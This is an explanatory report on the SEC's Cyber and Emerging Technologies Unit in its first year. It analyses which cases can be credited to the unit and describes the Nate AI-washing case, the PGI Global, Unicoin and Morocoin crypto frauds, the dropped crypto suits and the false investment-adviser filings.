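# The First-Year Enforcement Record of the SEC's Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit

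## What the unit is and which cases can be credited to it

The Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit (CETU) is a group of about 30 lawyers and fraud specialists at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that polices the sale and trading of stocks, bonds and other securities. It belongs to the SEC's Division of Enforcement, which investigates suspected violations and brings cases. The SEC created the unit on February 20, 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, to pursue fraud that involves artificial intelligence (AI), crypto assets, social media or hacking. CETU replaced a larger unit that had concentrated on crypto.

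The unit's first year ended on February 19, 2026. Its record is hard to establish because the SEC's published case list does not sort cases by unit, and other parts of the agency brought several of the technology-fraud cases of 2025. The best evidence is in the closing lines of the SEC's case announcements, where the agency usually names the staff who did the work.

### What the SEC can do, and who does it

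The SEC's powers are civil. It can sue in federal court or open an administrative proceeding, which it decides itself. In April 2025 it sued Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping-app company Nate, and sought remedies typical of its lawsuits (SEC, 2025). These were permanent injunctions, which are orders not to break the securities laws again; "conduct-based" injunctions, which forbid particular activities; a bar on serving as an officer or director of a public company; civil penalties; and disgorgement, the surrender of profits made by breaking the law, with interest. The claims in such a complaint are allegations, and a defendant can settle without admitting or denying them.

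The SEC cannot seek prison sentences, but criminal prosecutors can, and they often bring a parallel case over the same conduct. Allen Giltman, who took part in a scheme to sell fake certificates of deposit through sham websites, pleaded guilty in such a case and was sentenced to 87 months in prison. In its own case, the SEC (2025) obtained a judgment for $31.2 million in disgorgement, but the court deemed that sum satisfied by the restitution order in the criminal case, so the judgment did not increase the amount he owed. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the SEC's annual statistics had historically not reported such sums separately.

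The Division of Enforcement has regional offices, in cities such as New York, Philadelphia and Boston, that take many kinds of cases. It also has specialized units that each concentrate on one field, such as the Market Abuse Unit, which covers insider trading and manipulation. A unit's members can work in different offices, and staff from a unit and a regional office can work on the same case. In December 2025, for example, the SEC sued Morocoin Tech Corp. and six other entities over an alleged investment scam that used WhatsApp groups. According to the SEC (2025), two members of CETU and one member of the Philadelphia office investigated, supervisors from both oversaw them, and Philadelphia lawyers took charge of the litigation.

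### From the Cyber Unit to CETU

The SEC set up its Cyber Unit in 2017, during Trump's first presidency. In 2022, under Gary Gensler, President Biden's appointee as chair, the agency renamed it the Crypto Assets and Cyber Unit and announced that it would almost double to 50 people (CoinDesk, 2025). WilmerHale's *SEC Announces New "Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit"* (2025) describes the 2022 change as a rebranding towards crypto. The unit did grow to about 50 people, according to The Record's *SEC replaces cryptocurrency fraud unit*. Its successor, the Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit, has about 30, roughly two fifths fewer.

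Laura D'Allaird, whom the SEC put in charge of CETU, had been co-chief of its predecessor, the Crypto Assets and Cyber Unit, since December 2024, CyberScoop reported. CETU also took over cases that the earlier unit had begun, which complicates any count of what CETU achieved.

The reduction in staff coincided with a change of policy. On January 21, 2025, a month before CETU's creation, Acting Chairman Mark Uyeda formed the Crypto Task Force under Commissioner Hester Peirce to develop a regulatory framework for crypto assets. The announcement, quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Mid-Year Update* (2025), criticized the previous leadership for having "relied primarily on enforcement actions to regulate crypto retroactively and reactively". When the SEC (2025) announced CETU, which would pursue people who cheat investors, Uyeda said the unit would complement the task force and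 allow the agency to use its enforcement resources "judiciously". By the middle of 2025, the agency had dismissed or paused most of its pending suits against crypto businesses, including its case against the trading platform Coinbase, according to Willkie's *SEC Enforcement New Administration Update First Half of 2025* (2025).

The SEC gave the unit seven priority areas:

- fraud that uses emerging technologies, such as AI and machine learning;
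- fraud through social media, false websites or the dark web, the part of the internet that ordinary browsers do not reach;
- hacking to get material nonpublic information, meaning unpublished facts, such as coming earnings, that a reasonable investor would consider important;
- takeovers of retail investors' brokerage accounts;
- fraud involving crypto assets and blockchains, the shared digital ledgers that record them;
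- compliance with cybersecurity rules by the firms that the SEC regulates;
- fraudulent disclosures about cybersecurity by public companies.

The last two areas differ from the rest because they concern how legitimate businesses protect their systems and what they tell investors about it. In spring 2025, an official speaking for the unit gave a shorter list: misuse of technology to commit fraud, false statements about emerging technologies, and hacking to commit securities fraud. Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup May 2025* (2025), which reported the remarks, mentions neither compliance nor corporate disclosure among them. The official also named "AI washing", false or exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI. AI washing fits the founding list only loosely, because a company can make false claims about using AI when it uses none.

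The SEC's best-known case over cybersecurity disclosure ended during the year. The agency had sued the software company SolarWinds and its chief information security officer over what they told investors about the company's cybersecurity. A judge dismissed nearly all the claims in 2024, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for Q4 2025*. In November 2025 the parties dismissed the rest with prejudice, so the SEC cannot bring the case again. Neither defendant paid a penalty or accepted an injunction (Holland & Knight, 2025).

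### Why the unit's cases are hard to count

The SEC's own case list does not settle which cases can be credited to CETU. The SEC's *Addendum to Division of Enforcement Press Release* (2026) sorts every enforcement case of fiscal 2025 into eleven program areas, none of which is cyber, crypto or AI. Cases in CETU's field appear under different areas. The suit against Dmitrii Kushnarev over an alleged account-takeover scheme is listed under market manipulation, while the suits against Saniger and the crypto company Unicoin are listed under securities offerings. Outside tallies also group cases by subject. Chernin's *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement* counts 13 crypto actions by the SEC in calendar 2025, five of them before Gensler left in January. The other eight are not necessarily CETU's, since regional offices bring crypto cases too.

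Commentary and press releases can also make it harder to tell which cases belong to the unit. Holland & Knight cited the founding of CETU as an example of the SEC's continued activity in cybersecurity enforcement, but founding a unit is not a case. When the SEC (2025) announced its suit against Ramil Palafox, founder of the supposed crypto and currency trader PGI Global, it quoted D'Allaird at length as chief of the new unit, but the investigators it named came from the Philadelphia office and the Market Abuse Unit.

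The SEC also keeps a web page of sample cases, *Cyber, Crypto Assets and Emerging Technology*, which introduces CETU and then lists enforcement actions in seven areas of conduct. It is a poor guide to the unit's work. When the SEC last updated it on November 19, 2025, nine months after CETU's creation, it still listed a suit against the crypto trading firm Cumberland DRW that the agency had filed in October 2024 and dropped in March 2025. The five market-manipulation and offering suits listed next to Cumberland also date from October 2024. The page also listed the SolarWinds case, which ended the same month as the update. The page sorts cases by conduct and does not assign any to CETU, but because it introduces the unit first, readers could easily take them for the unit's work.

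### Four grades of credit

That leaves the staff credits, the lines in which the SEC names those who investigated and supervised a case. They support four grades of connection to CETU:

- "CETU investigated": the SEC names members of the unit among the investigators, alone or with other offices.
- "Chief supervised": the SEC names D'Allaird as a supervisor but no CETU investigator.
- "Inherited": the SEC filed the case before February 20, 2025, and later credited it to CETU.
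- "Subject area only": the case resembles one of the seven priorities, but the SEC names other offices, or none.

Morocoin and the less prominent case against Richard Kim, founder of Zero Edge, both meet the test for "CETU investigated". The SEC sued Kim in May 2025, alleging that he took about $3.7 million from investors who had paid for a blockchain-based online casino. Three investigators came from the New York office and two from CETU, according to the SEC (2025), and D'Allaird shared supervision with a New York official.

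"Chief supervised" is a weaker connection because a staff credit does not show whether the supervisor directed the investigation closely or did little more than approve it. D'Allaird and the Philadelphia office jointly supervised the Palafox case. For Kushnarev, the SEC (2025) named the chief of the Market Abuse Unit, an official in Atlanta, and D'Allaird as supervisors, but named no investigators.

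Giltman is the case CETU inherited. The SEC filed it in January 2022, and the investigation behind the complaint had ended three years before CETU existed. When the final judgment came in September 2025, the SEC nonetheless listed the two investigators and their supervisor as CETU staff.

| Date | Defendant | Priority area | CETU's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 7, 2025 | Richard Kim (Zero Edge) | Crypto assets | CETU investigated, with the New York office |
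| Dec. 22, 2025 | Morocoin and six others | Social media and false websites; crypto assets | CETU investigated, with the Philadelphia office |
| Apr. 22, 2025 | Ramil Palafox (PGI Global) | Crypto assets | Chief supervised, with the Philadelphia office |
| Sept. 22, 2025 | Dmitrii Kushnarev | Account takeovers | Chief supervised, with the Market Abuse Unit and the Atlanta office |
| Filed Jan. 5, 2022; judgment Sept. 11, 2025 | Allen Giltman | False websites | Inherited |
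| Filed Dec. 20, 2021; judgment May 22, 2025 | Vladislav Kliushin | Hacking for nonpublic information | Subject area only; Market Abuse Unit |
| Apr. 9, 2025 | Albert Saniger (Nate) | AI | Subject area only; San Francisco office |
| May 20, 2025 | Unicoin and four executives | Crypto assets | Subject area only; no office or unit named |
| Nov. 13, 2025 | Six purported investment advisers (six suits) | No exact fit; nearest is false websites | Subject area only; Boston office |
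| Nov. 25, 2025 | Yida Gao and Shima Capital | Crypto assets | Subject area only; Boston office |

CETU's staff thus investigated at least two new cases in the first year, and its chief supervised those and at least two more. The true figures may be higher. The addendum alone lists more than 80 federal suits the SEC filed between CETU's creation and the end of September 2025, and most have their own staff credit.

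A missing credit proves more in some announcements than in others. The SEC credits contributors fairly freely. When it announced the judgment against Kliushin, whom a jury had convicted over a scheme to trade on hacked earnings reports, the SEC (2025) thanked an IT forensics specialist, the agency's economists and the Market Abuse Unit, but did not mention CETU. Later announcements credit the unit even for modest help. In May 2026 the SEC (2026) credited it with "assistance" in a Fort Worth case against Nathan Fuller, who had allegedly promised investors AI trading bots, and in June the SEC named a CETU lawyer who had assisted the litigation against NanoBit, a case from 2024. The Saniger announcement places the investigators and their supervisors in San Francisco and does not mention CETU, which is decent evidence that the unit had no formal part in the case.

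The Unicoin case is less certain to be the CETU's. The SEC's *Unicoin, Top Executives Charged in Offering Fraud* (2025) lists three investigators and two supervisors without giving their offices or units. A CETU member could be among the five, but the announcement gives no basis for crediting the unit.

A case's subject matter is a poor guide to which part of the SEC brought it. The six suits of November 2025 accuse purported advisers of lying on Form ADV, the form on which investment advisers report their business to the SEC. The SEC (2025) credited that investigation to its Boston office. It also credited Boston with the case against Shima Capital, a crypto venture fund manager, filed twelve days later (SEC, 2025). One of the six purported advisers, AI Investment Education Foundation Ltd., is also a defendant in the Morocoin case, which CETU investigated. The two suits were filed less than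 six weeks apart, Boston's over the Form ADV and CETU's over the alleged scam. By August 2026, SEC's *False Forms ADV Filings* (2026) had announced 38 more Form ADV suits, which CETU both investigated and supervised.

### Two time frames

The SEC reports its results by fiscal year, and fiscal 2025 ran from October 1, 2024 to September 30, 2025. CETU existed for the last 223 days of it. The first 142 days fell under the predecessor unit, and mostly under Gensler's chairmanship. CETU's first year also covered the first 142 days of fiscal 2026, which began with a federal government shutdown from October 1 to November 12, 2025. The SEC filed the six Form ADV suits the day after the shutdown ended.

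The mismatch affects the cases in the table. The suits against Palafox, Kim, Kushnarev, Saniger and Unicoin count towards fiscal 2025. Morocoin, in which CETU had its largest documented role, falls in fiscal 2026 and is absent from the official list for 2025. Giltman and Kliushin are also absent, because that list goes by filing date. However, the SEC counts money in the year of the court's order, however old the case, and its 2025 total includes $14.9 billion from a suit it filed in 2009. The $31.2 million judgment against Giltman therefore belongs in the fiscal 2025 total, although the case is not on that year's list.

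## False claims about AI and crypto assets

In its statement of fiscal 2025 results, reprinted by CLS Blue Sky Blog, the SEC mentions the launch of CETU and then cites the suits over Nate, PGI Global and Unicoin as examples of its work on emerging technologies. Staff credits link only the PGI Global suit to the unit, through the unit's chief. The three suits still show which AI and crypto cases the SEC wanted to bring while it was dropping others.

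### Nate

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018 and marketed its app as a way to buy from any online shop with one tap. After the shopper pressed "buy", AI would supposedly choose the size, enter the billing and shipping details and confirm the order. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025) against him, Saniger told two venture capital funds in Nate's first fundraising round that AI was already doing this, and told one of them that an average order took 10 seconds.

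An employee of the other fund asked how often a human had to step in. On February 28, 2020, Saniger replied that "the automation piece" succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, assuming a globally representative set of users. For the sites that Nate's target customers used most, he put the figure above 99%. The SEC alleges that contract workers, mostly in the Philippines, were completing virtually every order by hand at the time. Each fund invested $4 million within five weeks of the email.

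On June 11, 2021, a Nate employee confirmed to Saniger in a Slack message that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Nate closed its second funding round that month, after selling about $34 million of shares to investors who had heard that its neural networks could shop on websites as people do. Saniger also sold $3 million of his own shares to one of those investors.

Prosecutors indicted Saniger on the day the SEC sued. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York described a Philippine call center where hundreds of "purchasing assistants" placed the orders (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). Saniger allegedly hid this work from investors and most of Nate's staff, restricted access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate, and told employees that the data was a trade secret. The SEC also alleges that he made engineers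 stand by during product demonstrations to push test purchases through, and gave them a "VIP" list of prospective investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those investors' orders quickly.

In the fall of 2021, with the holiday season approaching, Saniger told his engineers to build bots, simple programs that can buy only from sites they have been set up to handle. He had earlier dismissed such programs as "dumb bots" and warned in his pitch materials that they crashed whenever a shop changed its design. The bots completed a significant share of orders, raising Nate's automation rate from near zero. For this later period, the SEC objects that the bots were far cruder than the AI Saniger had advertised.

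In June 2022, the news site The Information published an article that cast doubt on Nate's use of AI. A planned third funding round failed, Nate closed in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly all their money in the company.

### When an AI claim is securities fraud

The SEC charged Saniger under Section 17(a) of the 1933 Securities Act and Section 10(b) of the 1934 Exchange Act, with its Rule 10b-5. Both are general bans on fraud in selling or trading securities, and neither mentions AI. In a case about false statements, the SEC has to prove that the statement was untrue or misleading, that it was material (important to a reasonable investor), and that the defendant was sufficiently at fault. Section 10(b) requires knowledge or recklessness, while negligence is enough under parts of Section 17(a).

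Whether Saniger's claim was false is less clear-cut than the contrast between 93% and zero suggests. He hedged his email, and the SEC alleges that it "implied" that most purchases needed no human. His lawyers could argue that he was describing how one component performed, not how Nate handled live orders. But the fund had asked about human involvement "today", which makes that reading hard to sustain. Prosecutors also acknowledge that Saniger bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it. It would have been true to tell investors only that Nate was trying to automate shopping, so the case depends on his claims that the AI already worked.

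The SEC argues that the claims were material because they concerned how advanced and scalable the technology was. If an app needs a worker for every order, its costs rise with every sale. The fund's question is evidence that investors cared, and so is the failure of the third round after the article appeared.

The SEC's evidence looks strongest on whether Saniger knew his claims were false. The SEC says engineering leads repeatedly told him that they had no working AI, and the Slack message gave the automation rate in writing. The standby engineers and VIP list are also difficult to explain unless he knew that the app could not do what he claimed, although secrecy about a product can have innocent reasons.

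AI washing is not a separate offense. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", which means exaggerating environmental benefits. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) groups Nate with technology frauds such as the blood-testing company Theranos, which allegedly ran most samples on modified commercial machines while advertising its own analyzer.

The SEC reached its first AI-washing settlements in March 2024, under Gensler, with two investment advisers that it said had advertised AI capabilities they lacked. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. In September 2024 the SEC sued the former head of Kubient, an advertising-technology company, for allegedly inventing results for its AI fraud detector. He pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

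Some fraud cases involving AI companies are not about AI washing. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (April 2026) examined an indictment that the Justice Department had presented as an AI case. The charges alleged sham transactions and false revenue figures, not false claims about AI. Debevoise still expected greater scrutiny of AI washing to follow.

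Quinn Emanuel calls the Saniger case the first about AI disclosures to head for trial, and expects a verdict to either validate the enforcement approach or expose its limits. An acquittal might expose those limits, but a verdict against Saniger would settle less. The alleged facts are so extreme that it would give little guidance on companies whose AI works but not as well as advertised, which is probably the more common problem.

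Both cases have moved slowly because Saniger lives in Barcelona. In July 2025 the SEC had not yet served him with its complaint, and *SEC and DOJ Warm Up to Enforcement over AI Washing* (Leiva, Kernisky and Magee, 2025) described the two actions as dormant. Saniger later waived extradition. He pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and was released on a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges over AI claims* (2025). The SEC eventually served him under the Hague Convention, a treaty on delivering court papers abroad.

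Quinn Emanuel reported that both cases were still in their early stages as of June 11, 2026. The civil court had scheduled its initial conference for June 26. In the criminal case, pretrial motions were due in September and a status conference was set for November 5.

### PGI Global

From January 2020 to October 2021, Ramil Palafox's PGI Global sold "membership packages" to investors around the world, who paid in bitcoin or ordinary money. The company said it would pool their funds to trade crypto assets and foreign currencies. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025) against Palafox, the company promised some investors returns of 0.5% to 3% a day, up to a total of 200%. At 3% a day, without compounding, an investment would reach that ceiling in 67 days.

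The SEC alleges that PGI Global did little or no trading. It says Palafox raised $198 million, that more than $57 million of this went to him, his family and other insiders, and that most of the rest went to earlier investors as supposed profits. Ponzi schemes work this way, paying old members' returns from new members' deposits, so the operator must keep finding new members or persuade the old ones not to withdraw.

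PGI Global rewarded members for recruiting others, with prizes that ranged from a Mont Blanc pen to cars and real estate. Each member also had an online dashboard that displayed invented gains, which encouraged people to leave their money in. The company encouraged its representatives to show screenshots of these dashboards to potential recruits. Palafox also allegedly moved bitcoin in circles between addresses he controlled, which made it look as if the company was trading.

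AI was a small part of PGI Global's sales pitch. The company's materials suggested that it had an "Auto Trading" platform that used AI to trade crypto assets, and the SEC alleges that no such platform existed. CETU's chief, Laura D'Allaird, singled out this claim when the SEC announced the suit, but the complaint lists it as one of several alleged lies, along with a claim that PGI Global held crypto licenses in the Philippines and Estonia. The scheme could have run the same way without any mention of AI, so PGI Global is at most a marginal case of AI washing.

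The criminal case has produced the firmest result of the three. Palafox pleaded guilty to wire fraud and money laundering in September 2025 and agreed to pay $62,692,007 in restitution (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia, *Praetorian Group International CEO pleads guilty to $200M bitcoin Ponzi scheme*). In February 2026, a week before CETU's first year ended, a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors counted at least 90,000 investors, who had put in more than $201 million and lost at least $62.7 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia, *Praetorian Group International CEO sentenced to 20 years in prison*).

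These totals fit the SEC's account fairly well. If investors put in $201 million and lost about $63 million, about $138 million went back to them. The SEC's figures show about $141 million left after the alleged misappropriation, and the SEC says Palafox paid most of that to investors. Prosecutors did not mention the AI platform in either of their announcements, so that part of the SEC's case remains an allegation.

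The plea did not by itself end the SEC's civil suit, which charges Palafox with fraud and selling unregistered securities. The agency also wants to recover investors' money from his wife, two other people and a family-run company. It alleges that they had no right to the money, which included about $320,000 towards his brother-in-law's mortgage, but does not accuse them of fraud. If the court orders Palafox to pay disgorgement, it could deem it satisfied by the criminal restitution, as the court did for Allen Giltman.

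### Unicoin

Unicoin sold "rights certificates" that promised buyers crypto tokens the company had not yet issued. It advertised the certificates in major airports, on television and on thousands of New York taxis, and more than 5,000 people bought them. The SEC alleges that the company misled buyers about how well the certificates were selling, what backed the tokens and whether the offering was registered.

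Unicoin said it had sold more than $3 billion in certificates. According to the SEC, it had raised at most $110 million, less than 4% of that sum, and most of the claimed sales were "illusory".

The company also said billions of dollars in real estate and shares of private companies would back the tokens. Its chief executive, Alex Konanykhin, repeated the real estate claim to Fortune (2024). The SEC alleges that Unicoin's assets were never worth more than a small fraction of that amount. TokenPost's *SEC Sues Unicoin Over $100M Crypto Fraud and False Real Estate Claims* lists properties in Argentina, Thailand, Antigua and the Bahamas that the company allegedly never acquired.

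Finally, Unicoin called the certificates and tokens "SEC-registered", and the SEC says they were not. The company filed periodic reports with the agency, but such reports do not register everything a company sells.

When it announced the suit, the SEC accused Unicoin's executives of deceiving buyers but not of diverting their money, which it had accused Palafox of doing. It said Konanykhin sold more than 37.9 million of his own certificates, partly to reach investors whom Unicoin had excluded from the offering in order to protect its exemption from registration.

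The SEC charged Unicoin, Konanykhin and two other executives with fraud. It also charged Unicoin and Konanykhin with selling unregistered securities. It accused a fifth defendant, general counsel Richard Devlin, only of negligence. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2025* (2025) reports that Devlin had drafted offering documents that contradicted the company's filings, and describes action against an in-house lawyer as rare. Devlin settled at the outset for $37,500, without admitting or denying the allegations.

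Unicoin rejected the charges. Silvina Moschini, a board member and former president, told Unlock Blockchain that the suit was an "assault on entrepreneurship and innovation", and the company pointed to five years of audited accounts. Konanykhin called the allegations "politically motivated fabrications" meant to block a stock-market listing, according to Digital Money Box's *Unicoin Fights Back*, and the company prepared to ask a federal judge in New York to dismiss the suit.

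Partisan hostility is a weak explanation for the SEC's allegations against Unicoin, because the agency pursued the company under two chairmen with nearly opposite crypto policies, though this does not prove the allegations. The SEC sent Unicoin a Wells notice, a warning that it intends to sue, in December 2024, under Gensler. The writer Molly White reported that the company had decided after Trump's election to break a standstill agreement with the agency. The SEC sued in May 2025, under Paul Atkins.

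### The seven crypto suits the SEC dropped

While the SEC was bringing these cases, it also dismissed seven crypto suits from the Gensler years, all between February and May 2025. It dropped the case against Coinbase on February 27, a week after creating CETU. On March 27 it ended three more, against the trading firm Cumberland DRW, the software company Consensys and Payward, which runs the Kraken exchange. Atkins took office as chairman on April 21, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Under him, the SEC dropped its suits against the blockchain company Dragonchain on April 30, the crypto promoter Ian Balina on May 2 and the exchange Binance on May 29.

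The Commission gives its reasons in its annual results, as reprinted by CLS Blue Sky Blog. It says that seven cases over crypto firms' failure to register identified no direct harm to investors and rested on a misreading of the securities laws. In its view, the previous leadership brought such cases to raise its numbers and used them to make policy that belonged in published rules. The SEC says it will continue to pursue fraud, which harms investors directly.

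The line between registration and fraud is less clear than this account suggests. Morrison Foerster notes that the SEC had also accused two Binance companies of making misleading statements about their controls against market manipulation. The SEC dropped that allegation of deception along with the rest.

Courts had also accepted parts of the legal theory that the Commission now rejects. The day after the Binance dismissal, Caroline Crenshaw, the Commission's only Democrat, objected that dropping the case did not erase the rulings in which judges had applied the Howey test to crypto offerings. Under that test, a deal is a security if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. In 2024, a judge imposed a $125 million penalty on the crypto company Ripple for breaking the registration rules. When the SEC and Ripple agreed in May 2025 to reduce the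 penalty to $50 million, the judge refused to approve the change because they had shown no "exceptional circumstances".

Crenshaw's point also matters for the fraud cases, because the SEC can sue Palafox only if his membership packages were securities. In its complaint, the SEC follows the Howey test closely, describing an arrangement in which PGI Global would pool the deposits and investors would earn "passive" income from the work of its team. Both the PGI Global and the Unicoin suits include registration charges. The SEC therefore still takes the view that a crypto offering can be a security that needs registering, but it has stopped pressing that view against several large businesses that it does not accuse of cheating their customers.

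Another objection is that fraud suits often come after the money has gone, whereas registration is meant to give investors reliable information before they buy. The SEC sued Palafox more than three years after PGI Global collapsed. The Commission could answer that its suit against Coinbase would not have helped Palafox's victims, since he never tried to register. That answer is fair for outright frauds but weaker for businesses that would comply if the rules were clear. For those businesses, much depends on whether the Crypto Task Force produces workable rules to replace the lawsuits.

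The law firm Duane Morris, in *Bringing Clarity to the New SEC Policy on Crypto*, took the Unicoin suit as a sign that the SEC's friendliness to crypto had limits, but could not say exactly where they were. Other suits allege larger frauds. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, sued the bankrupt firm Goliath Ventures over what they call a $400 million crypto Ponzi scheme, according to Law360's *SEC, CFTC Sue Goliath Over $400M Crypto Ponzi Scheme*. The SEC also accused BG Wealth Sharing and DSJ Exchange of taking $130 million through scam investment apps and submitting bogus filings to the agency, according to Law360's *SEC Claims Crypto Firms' Bogus Filings Fueled $130M Scam*.

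## Impersonation, account takeovers and hacking

The people behind Morocoin used invented names, unlike Albert Saniger, Ramil Palafox and Alex Konanykhin, who sold investments under their own. The SEC's suit over the Morocoin scheme names seven companies as defendants but no individuals. Most of the SEC's other impersonation and hacking cases from CETU's first year also involve shell companies or people abroad, and collecting money from such defendants is harder than suing them.

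### Morocoin

According to the SEC's *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2025), the scheme ran from at least January 2024 to January 2025 and began with advertisements on social media. Some featured deepfake videos (fabricated footage) of prominent financial professionals. People who responded joined "investment clubs" that were essentially WhatsApp groups. In each club, a "professor" commented on the markets and an "assistant" dealt with members day to day. Both sent trading tips that they said came from AI "signals". The SEC alleges that this AI did not exist, and that at least some of the screenshots of winning trades in the groups appear to have come from participants in the scheme.

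Once members trusted the club, the professor steered them towards crypto. Members of the AI Wealth club, for example, opened accounts on a trading site called Morocoin, which the professor said held the best licenses in the US crypto field. They paid by bank wire or in crypto, or handed cash to a courier. The same sum then appeared in their accounts, next to live crypto prices, and the balances rose and fell as they placed trades. The SEC says no trading took place and the assets they thought they were trading did not exist outside the scheme.

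The club then moved on to "security token offerings", which the professor compared to a company's first sale of shares on the stock market. In May and June 2024 it promoted SCT, a token from a supposed satellite communications company that the professor's AI program had valued at $20 billion. The assistant told one member to invest at least $1 million. To invest enough, the member took what he believed was a loan from Morocoin of 214,619 Tether, a crypto token designed to be worth one dollar. He came to believe his investment had grown to about $28 million. Neither the company nor the token existed, and Morocoin had not lent him anything.

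The fake loans gave the scheme a pretext to demand more money. The platforms told members who tried to withdraw their profits that they first had to repay their loans with money from outside their accounts. In June 2024, Morocoin also announced that the SEC was investigating it and would freeze all accounts for about three years. It gave members ten days to withdraw and offered to speed up the process for a fee. Some members repaid loans or paid fees, but according to the SEC, none of them got their money out, and the platforms eventually shut them out.

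The other clubs and platforms worked in much the same way. The complaint gives these losses for US investors identified so far:

| Platform | Clubs | Fake tokens | Lost in crypto | Lost in ordinary money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morocoin | AI Wealth, Lane Wealth | NNET, SCT | $5,520,032 | $4,120,319 | $9,640,351 |
| Berge | AI Investment Education Foundation | HMB | $254,729 | $426,000 | $680,729 |
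| Cirkor | Zenith | HMB | $1,632,376 | $2,087,256 | $3,719,632 |
| All | | | $7,407,137 | $6,633,575 | $14,040,712 |

The SEC counts 57 investors who lost crypto and 26 who lost ordinary money. Some may belong to both groups, so the average loss is between $169,000 and $246,000 per person.

The SEC (2024) brought its first two suits over scams like Morocoin in September 2024, against the people behind the fake platforms NanoBit and CoinW6. Before it filed Morocoin, the agency narrowed its view of which crypto assets it can regulate. The law firm McGuireWoods sees a tension between that view and the SEC's promise to keep pursuing crypto fraud. The SEC addresses this problem in Morocoin by arguing that the three fake tokens were sold as investment contracts and were therefore securities. It attributes most of the losses to the token offerings and the advance fees. Its claim to jurisdiction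 looks weaker for money that people deposited only to trade crypto, but shell companies run from abroad are unlikely to appear in court to challenge it.

That also limits what a judgment can do. The SEC is seeking injunctions and civil penalties against all seven companies, and disgorgement from the three platforms. But the money passed through at least 27 US bank accounts and a network of crypto wallets on its way overseas, and some investors wired theirs directly to China, Hong Kong or Indonesia. Washington State had dissolved three of the companies before the SEC sued, and Colorado listed the other four as delinquent.

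A judgment would establish how much the platforms owe, which could help if the authorities find assets to seize. The complaint lists 15 wallet addresses that received investors' money but does not ask the court to freeze them. An injunction against a shell company does little to stop its owners from setting up another. The suit may do more for people who have not yet paid, because it publicly names the clubs and platforms, and the SEC issued a warning about group chats alongside it.

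### False adviser filings and fake bank websites

One of the Morocoin clubs, AI Investment Education Foundation, took an extra step to look legitimate. On June 27, 2024, shortly before its WhatsApp group became active, it filed a Form ADV with the SEC as an "exempt reporting adviser", a category for some advisers to private funds, who must report to the SEC but need not register with it. The SEC does not endorse an adviser by accepting the form, but an investor who finds a company on the agency's website could easily think it does.

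The foundation was one of six purported advisers that the SEC (2025) sued on November 13, 2025, in cases it announced four days later. The others were AI Financial Education Foundation, Bluesky Eagle, Supreme Power, Invesco Alpha and Adamant Stone. Each claimed to manage between $1 million and $10 million from an office in New York or the Denver area. The SEC alleges that the businesses at those addresses had never heard of them. One address belonged to a jewelry store in a strip mall, according to Simpson Thacher's *SEC Charges Six Firms Impersonating as Investment Advisers* (2026). None of the six answered the SEC's requests for records to back up their claims.

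The charges concern only false statements in the forms and the failure to produce records, so the SEC does not have to prove that anyone lost money. The main source on the alleged fraud behind the forms is a criminal indictment of Guanhua Su, a Hong Kong businessman. According to the Justice Department's *Hong Kong Businessman Indicted for Role in Filing False SEC Investment Adviser*, Su and his co-conspirators created at least ten shell companies between February 2023 and March 2025 and filed false adviser forms for them.

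Prosecutors say others in the conspiracy used two of the shells, Bluesky Eagle and Wisdom Capital, in a "ramp-and-dump", a scheme in which insiders drive up a share price and then sell. In April 2024, people posing as advisers from the two firms urged WhatsApp users to buy shares in a Nasdaq-listed Cayman Islands company that did business in China. They promised returns of 300% to 500% and full compensation for any losses. While these investors were buying, foreign brokerage accounts sold as much as $211 million of the stock. Its price fell about 88% on April 17.

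Simpson Thacher connects all six SEC suits to this scheme, but the Justice Department describes only one of the six firms, Bluesky Eagle, as having a part in the share promotion. AI Investment Education Foundation allegedly served a different fraud, Morocoin. The SEC did not mention a ramp-and-dump when it announced the six suits, although it had formed a Cross-Border Task Force two months earlier partly to pursue such schemes. The indictment is only an allegation, and Su is presumed innocent.

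The SEC's inspector general, who looks into abuse of the agency's own processes, investigated Su. The agency's Boston office brought the six suits, and CETU's documented link to these companies is through Morocoin.

The suits have produced judgments quickly because the defendants did not respond. AI Financial Education Foundation did not answer the complaint by its December 10, 2025 deadline, according to Nicholson's *SEC Wins $1.18M Default Judgment Over Fabricated Form ADV Disclosures*. A New York court issued the first judgment on February 11, 2026, eight days before the end of CETU's first year, ordering Bluesky Eagle to pay $1.18 million, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC wins judgment barring Bluesky Eagle from Exempt Reporting Adviser Form ADV* (2026). By the end of July, the SEC had also won judgments against Supreme Power, Adamant Stone and both AI foundations.

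The SEC (2026) obtained a penalty of $1,182,254 against AI Investment Education Foundation, more than the firm had claimed to manage. The court also barred the firm's owners and executives from filing as exempt reporting advisers, but the SEC did not name them in its announcement. Collecting the money could be as difficult as in Morocoin.

False filings continued after the first six suits. On August 27, 2026, six months after its first year ended, CETU brought the 38 later suits over forms filed in 2025 and 2026. According to the SEC, many of the firms reported identical or nearly identical ownership and figures, and named auditors that appear in no public registry. Some of their websites showed fake SEC registration certificates. This time the agency also announced that the filings were no longer on its website, which may protect investors more than unpaid penalties do.

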